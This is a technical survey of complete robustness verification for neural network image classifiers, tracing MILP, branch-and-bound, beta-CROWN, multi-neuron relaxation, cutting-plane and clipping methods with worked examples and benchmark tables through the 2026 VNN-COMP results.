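|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, trained to lower a provable limit on loss | 0.1 | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 |
| MNIST, same design, trained on adversarial examples | 0.1 | 4,804 | 546 | 136 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer, trained with another kind of provable limit | 0.1 | 500 | 298 | 312 |
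| MNIST, larger convolutional, trained to lower a provable limit on loss | 0.3 | 48,064 | 576 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, trained to lower a provable limit on loss | 2/255 | 6,244 | 371 | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, trained to lower a provable limit on loss | 8/255 | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 |

The network with 500 ReLUs was the slowest to verify, and the MILP verifier timed out on 16.45% of the images. The incomplete method that the network's designers had built for it found proofs for 372 of those images.

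The residual network has the most unstable neurons but still took less time than the other CIFAR-10 network, so even the number of unstable neurons doesn't fully explain the solve times. One likely reason is that Wong and colleagues trained the residual network specifically to make linear relaxation tight. Its 1,906 unstable neurons allow up to 2^1906 cases, but Gurobi needed no branching for at least half of the images and explored three nodes or fewer for 95%. The hardest image took 5,022 nodes. The bounds also ruled out an average of 6.94 of the ten classes before the search, whereas on the 500-ReLU network they ruled out none.

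### Training networks to be easier to verify

Tjeng and colleagues noticed that many weights in the 500-ReLU network were close to zero. They set the smallest 80% of the weights in its hidden layer and the smallest 25% in its output layer to zero and rescaled the rest. With the same verifier, timeouts fell from 16.45% to 3.23%, while the error on unchanged images rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%.

Two of the three researchers then made this the aim of training itself. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, added a term to the training loss that penalises unstable neurons. For a ReLU whose input has bounds l and u, the penalty is

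−tanh(1 + u·l).

If the neuron is stable, l and u have the same sign and their product is positive, so the penalty is close to −1. If it is unstable, the product is negative, and the penalty rises towards +1 as the bounds move away from zero. Bounds of 1 and 2 give about −0.995, and bounds of −1 and 2 give about 0.76. Xiao and colleagues use a smooth function because a direct test of whether the signs match would have zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient descent could not use it. They compute l and u by interval arithmetic because its matrix operations can be differentiated during training. With these bounds, a stable neuron may be classed as unstable and penalised needlessly, but an unstable neuron is never classed as stable.

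The penalty was the last of several changes. All the networks in the next table share an architecture of two convolutional layers and one layer of 100 neurons, and all start from adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. The verifier is again the one from Tjeng and colleagues, and the task is MNIST at radius 0.1.

| Training, each row adding to the last | Test accuracy | Unstable ReLUs | Proven robust | Seconds for bounds + search |
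|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 1,518 | 19% | 651 + 2,970 |
| Penalty on large weights | 99.00% | 505 | 82.17% | 79 + 22 |
| Weights below 0.001 set to zero | 98.99% | 503 | 89.13% | 19 + 12 |
| ReLUs that rarely switch replaced by linear functions | 98.94% | 278 | 91.58% | 9.6 + 6.4 |
| Stability penalty | 98.68% | 101 | 94.33% | 5.0 + 0.5 |

The first row covers only 100 images, with a limit of one hour each, because verifying that network took too long. The other rows cover all 10,000 images, with a limit of 120 seconds each. The total time per image fell from about an hour to 5.5 seconds, while accuracy fell by half a percentage point. Most of the speedup came from the penalty on large weights, which pushes many weights to zero and so simplifies the linear programs. The penalty also reduced the number of unstable neurons by two thirds.

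Xiao and colleagues report that the stability penalty alone makes verification 4 to 13 times faster on MNIST, counting only search time, across radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Including the time spent computing bounds, which their full results also list, the gain is 2.4 to 3 times. A network trained with a stronger penalty had 84% fewer unstable neurons than one trained without the penalty, and the search was 65 times faster, but accuracy fell by one percentage point.

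Accuracy fell much more on CIFAR-10, where the search became 1.6 to 3.7 times faster. At a radius of 2/255, accuracy on unchanged images fell from 64.64% to 61.12%, while the share of images proven robust barely rose, from 45.53% to 45.93%. At 8/255, the proven share nearly tripled, from 7.09% to 20.27%, but accuracy on unchanged images fell from 50.69% to 40.45%. Accuracy against a gradient attack also fell, from 31.28% to 26.78%, so the new network was probably less robust, even though it was easier to prove robust.

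A larger architecture, with four convolutional layers and two layers of 512 neurons, did not help at that radius either. The verifier proved it robust on 19.8% of images, and computing bounds took nearly seven minutes per image on average. The best incomplete method in Xiao and colleagues' comparison certified 35.2% at a slightly smaller radius, on a network with 54.2% accuracy. Exact verification wasn't yet the best choice for someone who wanted a CIFAR-10 classifier with a guarantee.

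Part of the growth from 300 ReLUs to 107,496 therefore came from changing the networks. Experiments with removed steps show that better encoding and tighter bounds were also necessary. But for the two 4,804-ReLU MNIST networks, with the same design and verifier, different training alone changed the average time from 136 seconds to 3.5. Tjeng and colleagues also found that very few ReLUs were provably stable in networks not trained for robustness. Efforts to verify larger classifiers have continued to use certified training, including in 2024 to 2026.

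The benefit can also be specific to the radius used in training. When Tjeng and colleagues varied the radius for the MNIST network trained at 0.1, the number of ReLUs they couldn't prove stable rose sharply just above 0.102.

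## 2018 to 2022: branch and bound on graphics processors and CIFAR-10 networks

By 2018 there were several complete verifiers that used different methods. Reluplex repaired violated ReLUs, Planet searched like a logic solver, and the MILP encoding relied on Gurobi for the search. Bunel and colleagues showed that all of them can be described as branch and bound with different components, so researchers could replace one component and keep the rest. For image classifiers, the most important replacement was a faster way to compute bounds, which ran on graphics processors (GPUs) instead of calling a linear-programming solver for every case.

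### One algorithm with interchangeable parts

A branch-and-bound verifier keeps splitting a problem into cases until its bounds settle every case. The designer chooses which case to take next, how to split it and how to compute the bounds.

Reluplex and Planet both split ReLUs, but they bound the cases differently. For an unstable ReLU with input z, output y and upper bound u, Reluplex uses only y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y ≤ u. Planet's triangle relaxation replaces y ≤ u with a sloping upper bound. One small network in Bunel and colleagues' paper computes −ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) for s between −4 and 4, and the property to prove is that the output stays above −5. Under Reluplex's inequalities, both ReLUs can output 4 at the same time, so the lower bound is −8 and the verifier has to split. Planet's relaxation limits the sum of the two outputs to 4, so the lower bound is −4, which proves the property without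 a split.

Bunel and colleagues also built new verifiers from these parts. One uses a quick estimate to choose the input whose range, when split, should raise the bound most. It then splits that range and solves linear programs to compute the bounds. It decided 98.4% of 188 ACAS Xu properties within an hour, while Reluplex decided 79.3% within two hours. Some of this gain may come from the linear-programming software, because Reluplex used the free solver GLPK and the new verifier used Gurobi.

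### Splitting neurons instead of pixels

Splitting input ranges works well for an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. If a neuron takes all of them with weights of equal size, halving the range of one input narrows the neuron's range by one part in 6,144. A convolutional neuron that looks at a 4 × 4 window in three colours has only 48 inputs, so halving the range of one narrows the neuron's range by about 1%, but the split does nothing for first-layer neurons whose windows don't contain that pixel.

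Splitting a ReLU removes all of that neuron's relaxation error in both halves. The verifier can also split a neuron deep in the network, whose value depends on many pixels. Bunel and colleagues add that a large network has far more unstable ReLUs than inputs, so splitting only inputs leaves most of the available splits unused.

Choosing the split also takes time. The input-splitting rule above computes two bounds for every input, which would mean more than 6,000 bounds per split on CIFAR-10. Bunel and colleagues designed a faster rule for ReLUs, called BaBSR, which scores every unstable ReLU in one backward pass through the network. The score roughly estimates how much splitting that ReLU would improve the bound, and BaBSR splits the one with the highest score.

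BaBSR still solved a linear program for each case. On an MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs, each program took more than two seconds, so BaBSR could get through fewer than 1,800 cases an hour. On a smaller version with 1,226 ReLUs, each took 0.17 seconds, or about 21,000 cases an hour. A larger network also tends to need more cases.

### Adjusting the slope of the lower line

Xu and colleagues replaced most of these linear programs with bound propagation, which gives a linear function of the input. The minimum of that function over a box of inputs has a simple formula. The procedure is mostly matrix multiplication, which a GPU can do for hundreds of cases at once.

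As before, two straight lines enclose each unstable ReLU, and the lower one is αz, where z is the ReLU's input. The verifier uses the lower line if the ReLU adds to the output and the upper line if it subtracts from it. Any α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, but some give much better bounds than others.

The two-neuron network from the first section, y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.1), illustrates this. Let x range from −1 to 1. The first ReLU's input then lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and the second's between −1.1 and 0.9. Using the lower line for the first and the upper line for the second, which is 0.45(x + 1), gives

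y ≥ α(x + 0.5) − 0.9(x + 1).

With α = 0 the minimum of the right-hand side is −1.8, and with α = 1 it is −0.5. The best choice is α = 0.9, which gives −0.45. The true minimum of y is −0.3.

Xu and colleagues find good slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains networks. The verifier can stop after any number of steps, since every intermediate setting of the slopes gives valid bounds. The resulting bounds can be better than those from a linear program, which takes the limits l and u of the hidden neurons as fixed. Those limits also come from bound propagation and depend on the slopes in earlier layers, so gradient ascent can improve them together with the final bound.

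### Splitting one neuron

Suppose the property to prove is y > −0.4. The best bound so far, −0.45, is too low, so the verifier has to split. If it splits the second neuron, that neuron equals x − 0.1 in the "on" half. With α = 1 for the first neuron, the bound is then 0.7 − x, which is at least −0.3. In the "off" half, the second neuron contributes nothing, and α = 0 gives a bound of 0. Both bounds are above −0.4, so a single split completes the proof.

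Splitting the first neuron instead works less well. In its "off" half, the bound becomes −0.9(x + 1). The neuron is off only when x + 0.5 is at most 0, but Xu and colleagues' bound propagation ignores this condition after fixing the neuron as off. It therefore takes the minimum at x = 1, which is outside this half, and gets −1.8.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, added the missing condition with a multiplier β, which can be any number from 0 upwards. For a neuron with input z, they add βz to the bound if the neuron is off and −βz if it is on. Either term is zero or negative throughout the half in question, so the result is still a valid lower bound. In the example, the bound becomes

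−0.9(x + 1) + β(x + 0.5).

At β = 0.9 the terms in x cancel and the bound rises from −1.8 to −0.45. The "on" half also reaches −0.45 at best, so splitting the first neuron does not improve on the bound for the unsplit problem. Rules for choosing which neuron to split matter so much because some splits, like this one, do not improve the bound.

### Why *Fast and Complete* still needed linear programming

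If the verifier splits both neurons, one of the resulting cases is the impossible pattern from the first section, with the first neuron off and the second on. Without β, its bound for that case is 0.2 − 2x, which is too low to settle it.

Xu and colleagues used linear programming to get out of such dead ends. Their program uses bound propagation until it has 12,000 unsettled cases, then passes them to a linear-programming solver that takes every split condition into account. If the solver settles a case or finds it impossible, the program also tries the larger case it was split from, since settling that one removes all the cases under it.

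With multipliers, the impossible case settles itself. The bound is

0.2 − 2x + β₁(x + 0.5) − β₂(x − 0.1),

and setting β₁ = β₂ + 2 turns it into 1.2 + 0.6β₂. This is already above −0.4 at β₂ = 0, and it grows without limit as β₂ increases, which can only happen if no input satisfies the conditions.

Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with these multipliers is complete without a linear-programming solver. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, it only has to find the best multipliers. Every local maximum of that problem is also a global maximum, so gradient ascent with suitable step sizes reaches the optimum or shows that the case is impossible. The verifier rarely gets to this stage, because it usually finishes or runs out of time first.

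They also proved that the best α and β give exactly the linear program's bound when the hidden neurons' limits stay fixed. Adjusting those limits too can give a tighter bound, but they found this too slow to do for every case. For most networks they optimise the limits once at the start, then update only those of the neurons they split, which lets the verifier examine far more cases.

### Results on three small CIFAR-10 networks

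Both teams used three convolutional CIFAR-10 classifiers called Base, Wide and Deep, all trained for robustness. Base and Wide have two convolutional layers, and Deep has four. In all three, the final hidden layer has 100 neurons. Xu and colleagues give 3,756 ReLUs for Deep, but this is probably a misprint, because its layer sizes add up to 6,756 if its convolutions shrink the image in the usual way.

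Each property is that the network never chooses one particular wrong class within a radius set separately for each image. Full local robustness requires a proof against all nine wrong classes, so these properties are weaker than the ones Tjeng and colleagues verified.

Xu and colleagues tested their two changes separately, with BaBSR as the baseline and a limit of one hour per property. The table gives the average time in seconds.

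| Properties | BaBSR with linear programs | Many cases at once, fixed slopes | One case at a time, adjusted slopes | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 522 | 587 | 94 | 12 |
| Base, medium | 1,335 | 1,470 | 361 | 42 |
| Base, hard | 2,875 | 3,014 | 1,384 | 634 |
| Wide | 3,326 | 3,457 | 737 | 375 |
| Deep | 2,855 | 2,999 | 287 | 82 |

Processing many cases at once on a GPU was slightly slower than the baseline when the slopes were fixed, because the bounds were too loose to settle many of the cases. Adjusting the slopes made verification 2 to 10 times faster, and the two changes together made it 4.5 to 44 times faster. The share of properties left undecided fell from 50% to 8.5% on Wide and from 54% to 1.6% on Deep. Even on a single CPU core, the new verifier was much faster than BaBSR, so the speedup came from better bounds as well as better hardware.

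Wang and colleagues then ran their verifier on 100 properties per network, again with a one-hour limit. They chose which neurons to split using filtered smart branching, which takes a few candidates with high BaBSR scores, computes a quick bound for each and keeps the one with the best bound. The parameter counts in the next table follow from the layer sizes.

| Network | ReLUs | Parameters | BaBSR | Xu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
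|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3,172 | 106,000 | 2,368 s, 36% undecided | 695 s, 17% undecided | 118 s, 3% undecided |
| Wide | 6,244 | 215,000 | 2,871 s, 49% undecided | 496 s, 9% undecided | 78 s, 2% undecided |
| Deep | 6,756 | 55,000 | 2,751 s, 39% undecided | 106 s, 1% undecided | 5.7 s, none undecided |

Deep has the fewest parameters and the most ReLUs, but it was the quickest of the three for both GPU verifiers.

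Wang and colleagues claim a speedup of up to three orders of magnitude over verifiers based on linear programming. The averages in the table give speedups of 20 times on Base, 37 times on Wide and about 480 times on Deep. These figures understate the gain in one respect, because BaBSR stopped after an hour on more than a third of the properties and might have needed much longer. But the times come from different computers. Wang and colleagues used an RTX 3090, a newer and faster GPU than Xu and colleagues' GTX 1080 Ti, and took the other tools' times from earlier reports.

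Wang and colleagues' verifier is faster because it gets through cases much more quickly, although its bounds are not tighter on every case. On Base, BaBSR examined 1,021 cases on average and the newer verifier examined 208,018. Dividing the average times by these numbers gives about 2.3 seconds per case for BaBSR and 0.6 milliseconds for the newer verifier, a ratio of about 4,000.

The VNN-COMP 2021 competition gives a fairer comparison of tools, because they all ran on hardware of equal cost. Wang and colleagues entered α,β-CROWN, a tool built on the methods described here. They report that it won with the highest total score of the twelve tools and verified the most instances in eight benchmarks.

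### Stopping early on larger classifiers

A complete verifier can also stop after a few minutes and return whatever it has proven so far. Wang and colleagues used theirs this way on larger networks, checking the full robustness property against all wrong classes. One of these networks, ConvBig, has four convolutional layers, two layers of 512 neurons and a total of 62,464 ReLUs. It was trained with adversarial examples but without certified training.

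At a radius of 2/255, the verifier proved ConvBig robust on 51.6% of 1,000 test images, taking an average of 15 seconds per image. An attack failed on 55.0% of the images, so no verifier could have proven more than that. This leaves 3.4% of the images undecided, about one in sixteen of those on which the attack failed.

The gap was much larger on CNN-B-Adv, another adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Its layer sizes imply about 16,600 ReLUs, roughly a quarter as many as ConvBig has. At the same radius, Wang and colleagues' verifier proved the network robust on 46.5% of 200 images, while the attack failed on 65.0%. An incomplete verifier had proven only 32.8%. It used semidefinite programming, a more powerful but much slower kind of optimisation, and took more than 25 hours per image, compared with 32 seconds for theirs.

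### Bounding several neurons together

All the bounds so far relax each ReLU separately, which loses information about how neurons depend on each other. For example, a simple network in Xu and colleagues' paper computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1, so its output is always 0. Under separate relaxations, the first ReLU can be 0 at x = 0 while the second is 0.5, so the lower bound is −0.5 even with the best slope. Adding the condition that both ReLUs have equal outputs gives the exact answer of 0 without a split.

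*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) presents MN-BaB, a complete verifier built around conditions of this kind. MN-BaB computes linear inequalities that link the inputs and outputs of several ReLUs in a layer. Each inequality has its own multiplier, which works like β, and gradient ascent adjusts all the slopes and multipliers together.

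MN-BaB also uses the multipliers to help choose which neuron to split. A large multiplier means that the final bound depends strongly on that inequality, so MN-BaB gives higher scores to neurons that appear in many such inequalities. It then divides each score by the estimated computation the split would require. Splitting an early neuron, for example, means recomputing the limits in every later layer.

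Ferrari and colleagues argued that the established test networks were too heavily regularised, and so too easy, to show progress. They therefore trained three residual networks with higher accuracy. ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B have the same architecture, with six layers of ReLUs, but they trained ResNet6-A against attacks at a radius of 4/255 and ResNet6-B against stronger attacks at 8/255. ResNet8-A has one more residual block and was trained in the same way as ResNet6-A.

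The results below cover 1,000 test images for ConvSmall, a network with two convolutional layers, and for ConvBig. They cover 100 images for each residual network, where MN-BaB had a limit of ten minutes per image.

| Network | ReLUs | Radius | Accuracy | Attack fails | Wang and colleagues prove | MN-BaB proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvSmall | 4,852 | 2/255 | 63.0% | 48.1% | 46.3% | 46.1% |
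| ConvBig | 62,464 | 2/255 | 63.1% | 55.0% | 51.6% | 51.5% |
| ResNet6-A | 10,340 | 1/255 | 84% | 75% | 52% | 55% |
| ResNet6-B | 10,340 | 1/255 | 79% | 71% | 67% | 67% |
| ResNet8-A | 11,364 | 1/255 | 83% | 70% | 18% | 23% |

Ferrari and colleagues claim gains of up to 28%. That largest gain is on ResNet8-A, where the number of proven images rose from 18 to 23 out of 100, or five percentage points. Of the 70 images on which the attack failed, 47 are still undecided. For ConvBig, they quote 50.3% from an earlier version of Wang and colleagues' work. The later figure is 51.6%, which removes MN-BaB's apparent lead.

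Tests with parts of MN-BaB switched off help explain why the gains are modest. On ResNet6-A, without splitting, bound propagation verified 30 images in an average of 0.4 seconds per image, and adding joint inequalities raised this to 39 images in an average of 13 seconds. When the verifier split neurons with the BaBSR rule, adding joint inequalities raised the number of verified images from 42 to 47 and cut the average time from 247 to 213 seconds. The inequalities reduced the number of cases by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but each case took far longer, which offset much of the reduction.

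Older methods were still competitive on small networks. ERAN, a tool that combines joint inequalities with a partial MILP encoding, verified 47.2% of the ConvSmall images, more than either branch-and-bound tool, but only 11% of the images on ResNet8-A.

### The survey's estimate of the limit

Li, Xie and Li estimated in *SoK*, their survey of robustness proofs, that the complete verifiers of the time could handle up to about 10⁵ neurons in networks trained for certifiability and about 10⁴ in others.

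The higher figure is consistent with the residual network of 107,496 ReLUs that Tjeng and colleagues had verified with MILP. However, certified training did not guarantee successful verification at that size. Ferrari and colleagues also tested an MNIST classifier with 88,500 ReLUs and certified training. At a radius of 0.18, MN-BaB proved it robust on 19.2% of the images, although the attack failed on 37.3%. Wang and colleagues' verifier ran out of memory on this network in every configuration that Ferrari and colleagues tried.

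For networks without certified training, the results were even less closely tied to size. ConvBig has six times as many neurons as the estimated limit of 10⁴, yet Wang and colleagues verified 94% of the images on which the attack had failed. On ResNet8-A, which is almost exactly at that limit, MN-BaB verified 33%, even though the radius was half as large.

The effect of training is especially clear in the two ResNet6 networks, which share an architecture and were tested on the same images at the same radius. MN-BaB proved robustness for 73% of the images that withstood the attack on ResNet6-A and 94% of those that withstood it on ResNet6-B, but ResNet6-B was five percentage points less accurate. The survey's figures are therefore reasonable as orders of magnitude for 2020 to 2022, but a network's training could matter more than a sixfold difference in neuron count. All of these networks were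 much smaller than a typical ImageNet classifier, and Wang and colleagues listed this as a limitation of all branch-and-bound verifiers, including their own.

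## 2022 to 2026: residual networks on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet

Wang et al. and Ferrari et al. verified classifiers that sort images into ten classes. For VNN-COMP 2022, the team that builds α,β-CROWN proposed larger residual networks for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200. Three of these networks were still in the competition in 2026, when the best tools decided 80% of the CIFAR-100 instances and 89% of the TinyImageNet instances within the limit of 100 seconds per instance. However, the team had filtered the images and had trained the networks to be verifiable.

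### Three networks and a filter

All three networks have eight residual blocks, and the larger CIFAR-100 network has almost the same layout as ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The table's last three columns give shares of the test images at a radius of 1/255.

| Network | Convolutional layers | ReLUs | Parameters | Accuracy | Attack fails | Plain CROWN proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
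| CIFAR-100, medium | 17 | 55,460 | 2.5 million | 54.6% | 40.4% | 29.1% |
| CIFAR-100, large | 19 | 286,820 | 3.8 million | 53.2% | 39.3% | 29.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 17 | 172,296 | 3.6 million | 35.0% | 21.9% | 13.5% |

CROWN is a single pass of linear bound propagation with fixed slopes and no splitting.

The parameter counts come from Ladner and colleagues. In 2022 the team gave 10.1, 15.2 and 14.4 million for the same networks, each four times as high. A parameter usually takes four bytes, so the 2022 figures are probably file sizes in megabytes. The medium network's ReLU count is also a little uncertain, because the team gave the same number for a smaller network with nine convolutional layers.

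The large network has 2.7 times as many ReLUs as the residual network that Tjeng and colleagues had verified by early 2019. The radius is smaller, at 1/255 instead of 8/255, but the new network classifies more than half of the images correctly with 100 classes, while the old one classified 27% correctly with ten.

Each property requires a proof against all the other classes, 99 for CIFAR-100 and 199 for TinyImageNet. The team removed the images that plain CROWN can prove, then drew 100 for each CIFAR-100 network and 200 for TinyImageNet. About 18% of the CIFAR-100 instances have a known counterexample, and the team kept these to expose tools that wrongly claim a proof.

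The filter removes most of the test set. On the medium network, plain CROWN proves 29.1% of the images robust, and another 59.6% are either misclassified or can be successfully attacked. Neither CROWN nor the attack settles the remaining 11.3%. This unsettled share is 9.4% for the large network and 8.3% for TinyImageNet. Most of the benchmark comes from these unsettled images, so it is much harder than the full test set.

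### Cuts from a solver and cuts from settled cases

With fixed limits on the hidden neurons, Wang and colleagues' method can at best match a linear program's bound. To get a tighter bound without splitting, a verifier needs inequalities that the linear program lacks. One kind is the cutting plane, or cut, which every real on/off pattern satisfies but which rules out some of the fractional settings that the relaxation allows.

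The two-neuron network y = ReLU(x + 0.5) − 2 ReLU(x − 0.1), with x between −1 and 1, has a simple cut. Let a₁ and a₂ be 1 if the first and second neuron are on and 0 if they are off. The second neuron is never on while the first is off, so a₂ ≤ a₁ is a valid cut. Suppose the property is again y > −0.4 and the verifier splits the first neuron. Without the cut, the lower bound on y in the "off" half was −0.45, too low to prove the property. With the cut, a₁ = 0 forces a₂ = 0, so y is 0 throughout that half and the property holds there.

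*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, which lets bound propagation on a GPU use any linear cut. Each cut gets its own multiplier, as in MN-BaB. The cuts come from a general-purpose mixed-integer programming solver, the kind Tjeng and colleagues had used for the whole search. According to the paper, the method is limited to ReLU networks, and stronger or faster cuts may exist because a generic solver doesn't exploit the structure of neural network problems.

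A later method, BICCOS (Branch-and-bound Inferred Cuts with Constraint Strengthening), gets its cuts from the verifier's own search. The α,β-CROWN team added it to their tool in 2024. According to the team's description in Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, the aim was to handle large networks without an external solver.

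Once the verifier has settled a case, no counterexample can have that combination of neuron states. If the case fixes the neurons in a set P as on and those in a set Q as off, the following inequality excludes it:

(sum of a over P) − (sum of a over Q) ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. For the impossible pattern in the example, with the first neuron off and the second on, this gives a₂ − a₁ ≤ 0, the same cut as before. Such a cut can also exclude real inputs, but only ones that the verifier has already shown to be safe. It helps with other open cases that share some of the same choices. If the proof did not depend on one of the choices, the verifier can drop it from the cut, which then excludes twice as many combinations. Planet had done something similar in 2017 when it recorded small sets of contradictory choices.

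### Clipping the input region after a split

*Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou and colleagues, addresses the fixed limits on the hidden neurons, which apply to the whole input region. After a split, only part of that region matters, and the neurons' limits over that part may be much tighter.

In the two-neuron example, splitting the first neuron used to leave the bound at −0.45. In the "off" half, x + 0.5 is at most 0, so the verifier can reduce the range of x from [−1, 1] to [−1, −0.5]. The input to the second neuron is then at most −0.6, so that neuron is off and y is 0. In the "on" half, x lies between −0.5 and 1, and the input to the second neuron lies between −0.6 and 0.9. The upper line for that neuron becomes 0.6(x + 0.5), which gives

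y ≥ (x + 0.5) − 1.2(x + 0.5) = −0.2(x + 0.5).

This is at least −0.3, the true minimum. Both halves are now above −0.4, so the split that had achieved nothing completes the proof.

In a real network, the split neuron depends on thousands of inputs through several layers. Bound propagation has already computed a linear function of the image x, g·x + h, that never exceeds the neuron's input. If a case requires the neuron to be off, the neuron's input is at most zero, so g·x + h ≤ 0 throughout that case. Each split thus gives the verifier a linear constraint on the image with almost no extra computation.

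Zhou and colleagues use these constraints in two ways. The first, relaxed clipping, shrinks the range of each input value separately. If inputs x₁ and x₂ both lie between 0 and 1 and their sum must be at most 0.5, neither can exceed 0.5, so the region becomes a smaller box. The verifier then recomputes the limits of all hidden neurons from linear functions it has already stored. For a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for a new pass of bound propagation.

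The smaller box still contains points that break the constraint, such as x₁ = x₂ = 0.5. A neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ would have an upper limit of 1 on this box, when the true limit is 0.5. Complete clipping finds the true limit by applying the constraint directly to the neuron. To minimise a neuron's linear function a·x + c, it maximises

D(β) = min over the box of (a + βg)·x + c + βh, with β ≥ 0.

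D is piecewise linear, and its slope changes only where a coefficient aᵢ + βgᵢ changes sign, at β = −aᵢ/gᵢ. The program sorts these values and finds the one where the slope stops being positive. With several constraints, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues compared this with Gurobi, limited to ten steps of the simplex method. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round and their GPU program took 0.0028 seconds, with similar errors. On networks with many unstable neurons, they apply complete clipping only to the neurons with the highest BaBSR scores.

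The α,β-CROWN team entered the method in the 2025 competition and describes it as that year's new component in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

### How much each method added

Zhou and colleagues ran the methods on the same hardware. In the next table, the baseline is the branch-and-bound method of Wang and colleagues. The upper limit is the number or share of images that might be robust because no attack succeeded on them. The first two rows are small CIFAR-10 networks at a radius of 2/255. The third row covers 30 hard properties of the Base, Wide and Deep networks from the previous section.

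| Test set | Baseline | With solver cuts | With BICCOS | With BICCOS and clipping | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-B-Adv | 47.0% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
| CNN-A-Mix | 42.0% | 47.5% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 53.0% |
| Base, Wide and Deep | 20 of 30 | 25 | 25 | 27 | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 | 119 of 200 | – | 121 | 131 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet | 135 of 200 | – | 138 | 144 | 157 |

Cuts helped most on the small networks. On Base, Wide and Deep, the solver's cuts settled five of the nine properties the baseline had missed. Zhou and colleagues give no results with solver cuts for the two larger sets, where BICCOS added only two proofs on CIFAR-100 and three on TinyImageNet. Clipping added ten more on CIFAR-100 and six on TinyImageNet. Together, BICCOS and clipping closed about a quarter of the gap to the upper limit on CIFAR-100 and two fifths of it on TinyImageNet.

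These gains are useful but small. The 96% reduction in the number of cases that the paper highlights comes from a controller benchmark with few inputs. On CNN-B-Adv, which had no certified training, all the methods together raised the proven share by only 4.5 percentage points and left 13.5 points undecided.

### The 2026 results

Ladner and colleagues report these numbers of proofs and counterexamples for the 2026 competition. Each benchmark has 200 instances.

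| Tool | CIFAR-100: proofs + counterexamples | TinyImageNet: proofs + counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 127 + 33 = 160 | 139 + 38 = 177 |
| Vibecheck | 125 + 33 = 158 | 139 + 39 = 178 |
| NeuralSAT | 104 + 33 = 137 | 100 + 36 = 136 |
| Bright | 89 + 33 = 122 | 104 + 36 = 140 |
| PyRAT | 88 + 31 = 119 | 75 + 35 = 110 |
| SuperSimple | 0 + 33 = 33 | 0 + 35 = 35 |

SuperSimple, the minimal tool that never splits, found as many CIFAR-100 counterexamples as any other tool but proved nothing, partly because of the filter, though it also ran without a GPU. Almost all of the difference between the tools on CIFAR-100 is therefore in how many instances they proved.

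The α,β-CROWN team proposed both benchmarks and trained the networks with the kind of bounds its tool computes, which could have given the tool an advantage. Even so, Vibecheck did about as well on CIFAR-100 and decided one more instance on TinyImageNet. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with an AI coding assistant.

The proof counts are slightly lower than the 131 and 144 that Zhou and colleagues report for their best configuration. The hardware differed, and the images may have too, so the lower counts don't mean the tool got worse.

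α,β-CROWN left undecided 40 of the 167 CIFAR-100 instances for which no counterexample was found. Averaged over the two networks, 10.4% of the test images remain after filtering, so roughly 2.5% of the whole test set would be undecided. The same calculation gives about 1% for TinyImageNet. Both estimates assume that the sampled images are representative of those left after filtering and that the attack used in 2022 was about as strong as those in the 2026 tools.

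### Certified training with harder instances

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks date from 2022, and training methods have improved since. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six newer classifiers and used them to build the Challenging Certified Training benchmark. He first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table below, certified accuracy is the share of all images on which the network is correct and proven robust. The last column excludes images with a known counterexample, including misclassified ones, and gives the share of the remaining images that timed out.

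| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Timeouts among images without a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 8% |
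| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 12% |

In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 properties timed out at 1,000 seconds each, which adds up to about 35 days of computing without an answer. Kaulen argues that verification has become a bottleneck for certified training, because a more robust network is of limited use if nobody can prove its robustness in a reasonable time.

The two CIFAR-10 networks for radius 2/255 illustrate this. The wide network has a certified accuracy of 60.28%, against 66.04% for the narrower one, but if every input that timed out were in fact robust, the figures would be 74.61% and 72.62%. Complete verification was supposed to give exact figures, as it had for Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST classifier, but here the timeouts leave it unclear which network is more robust.

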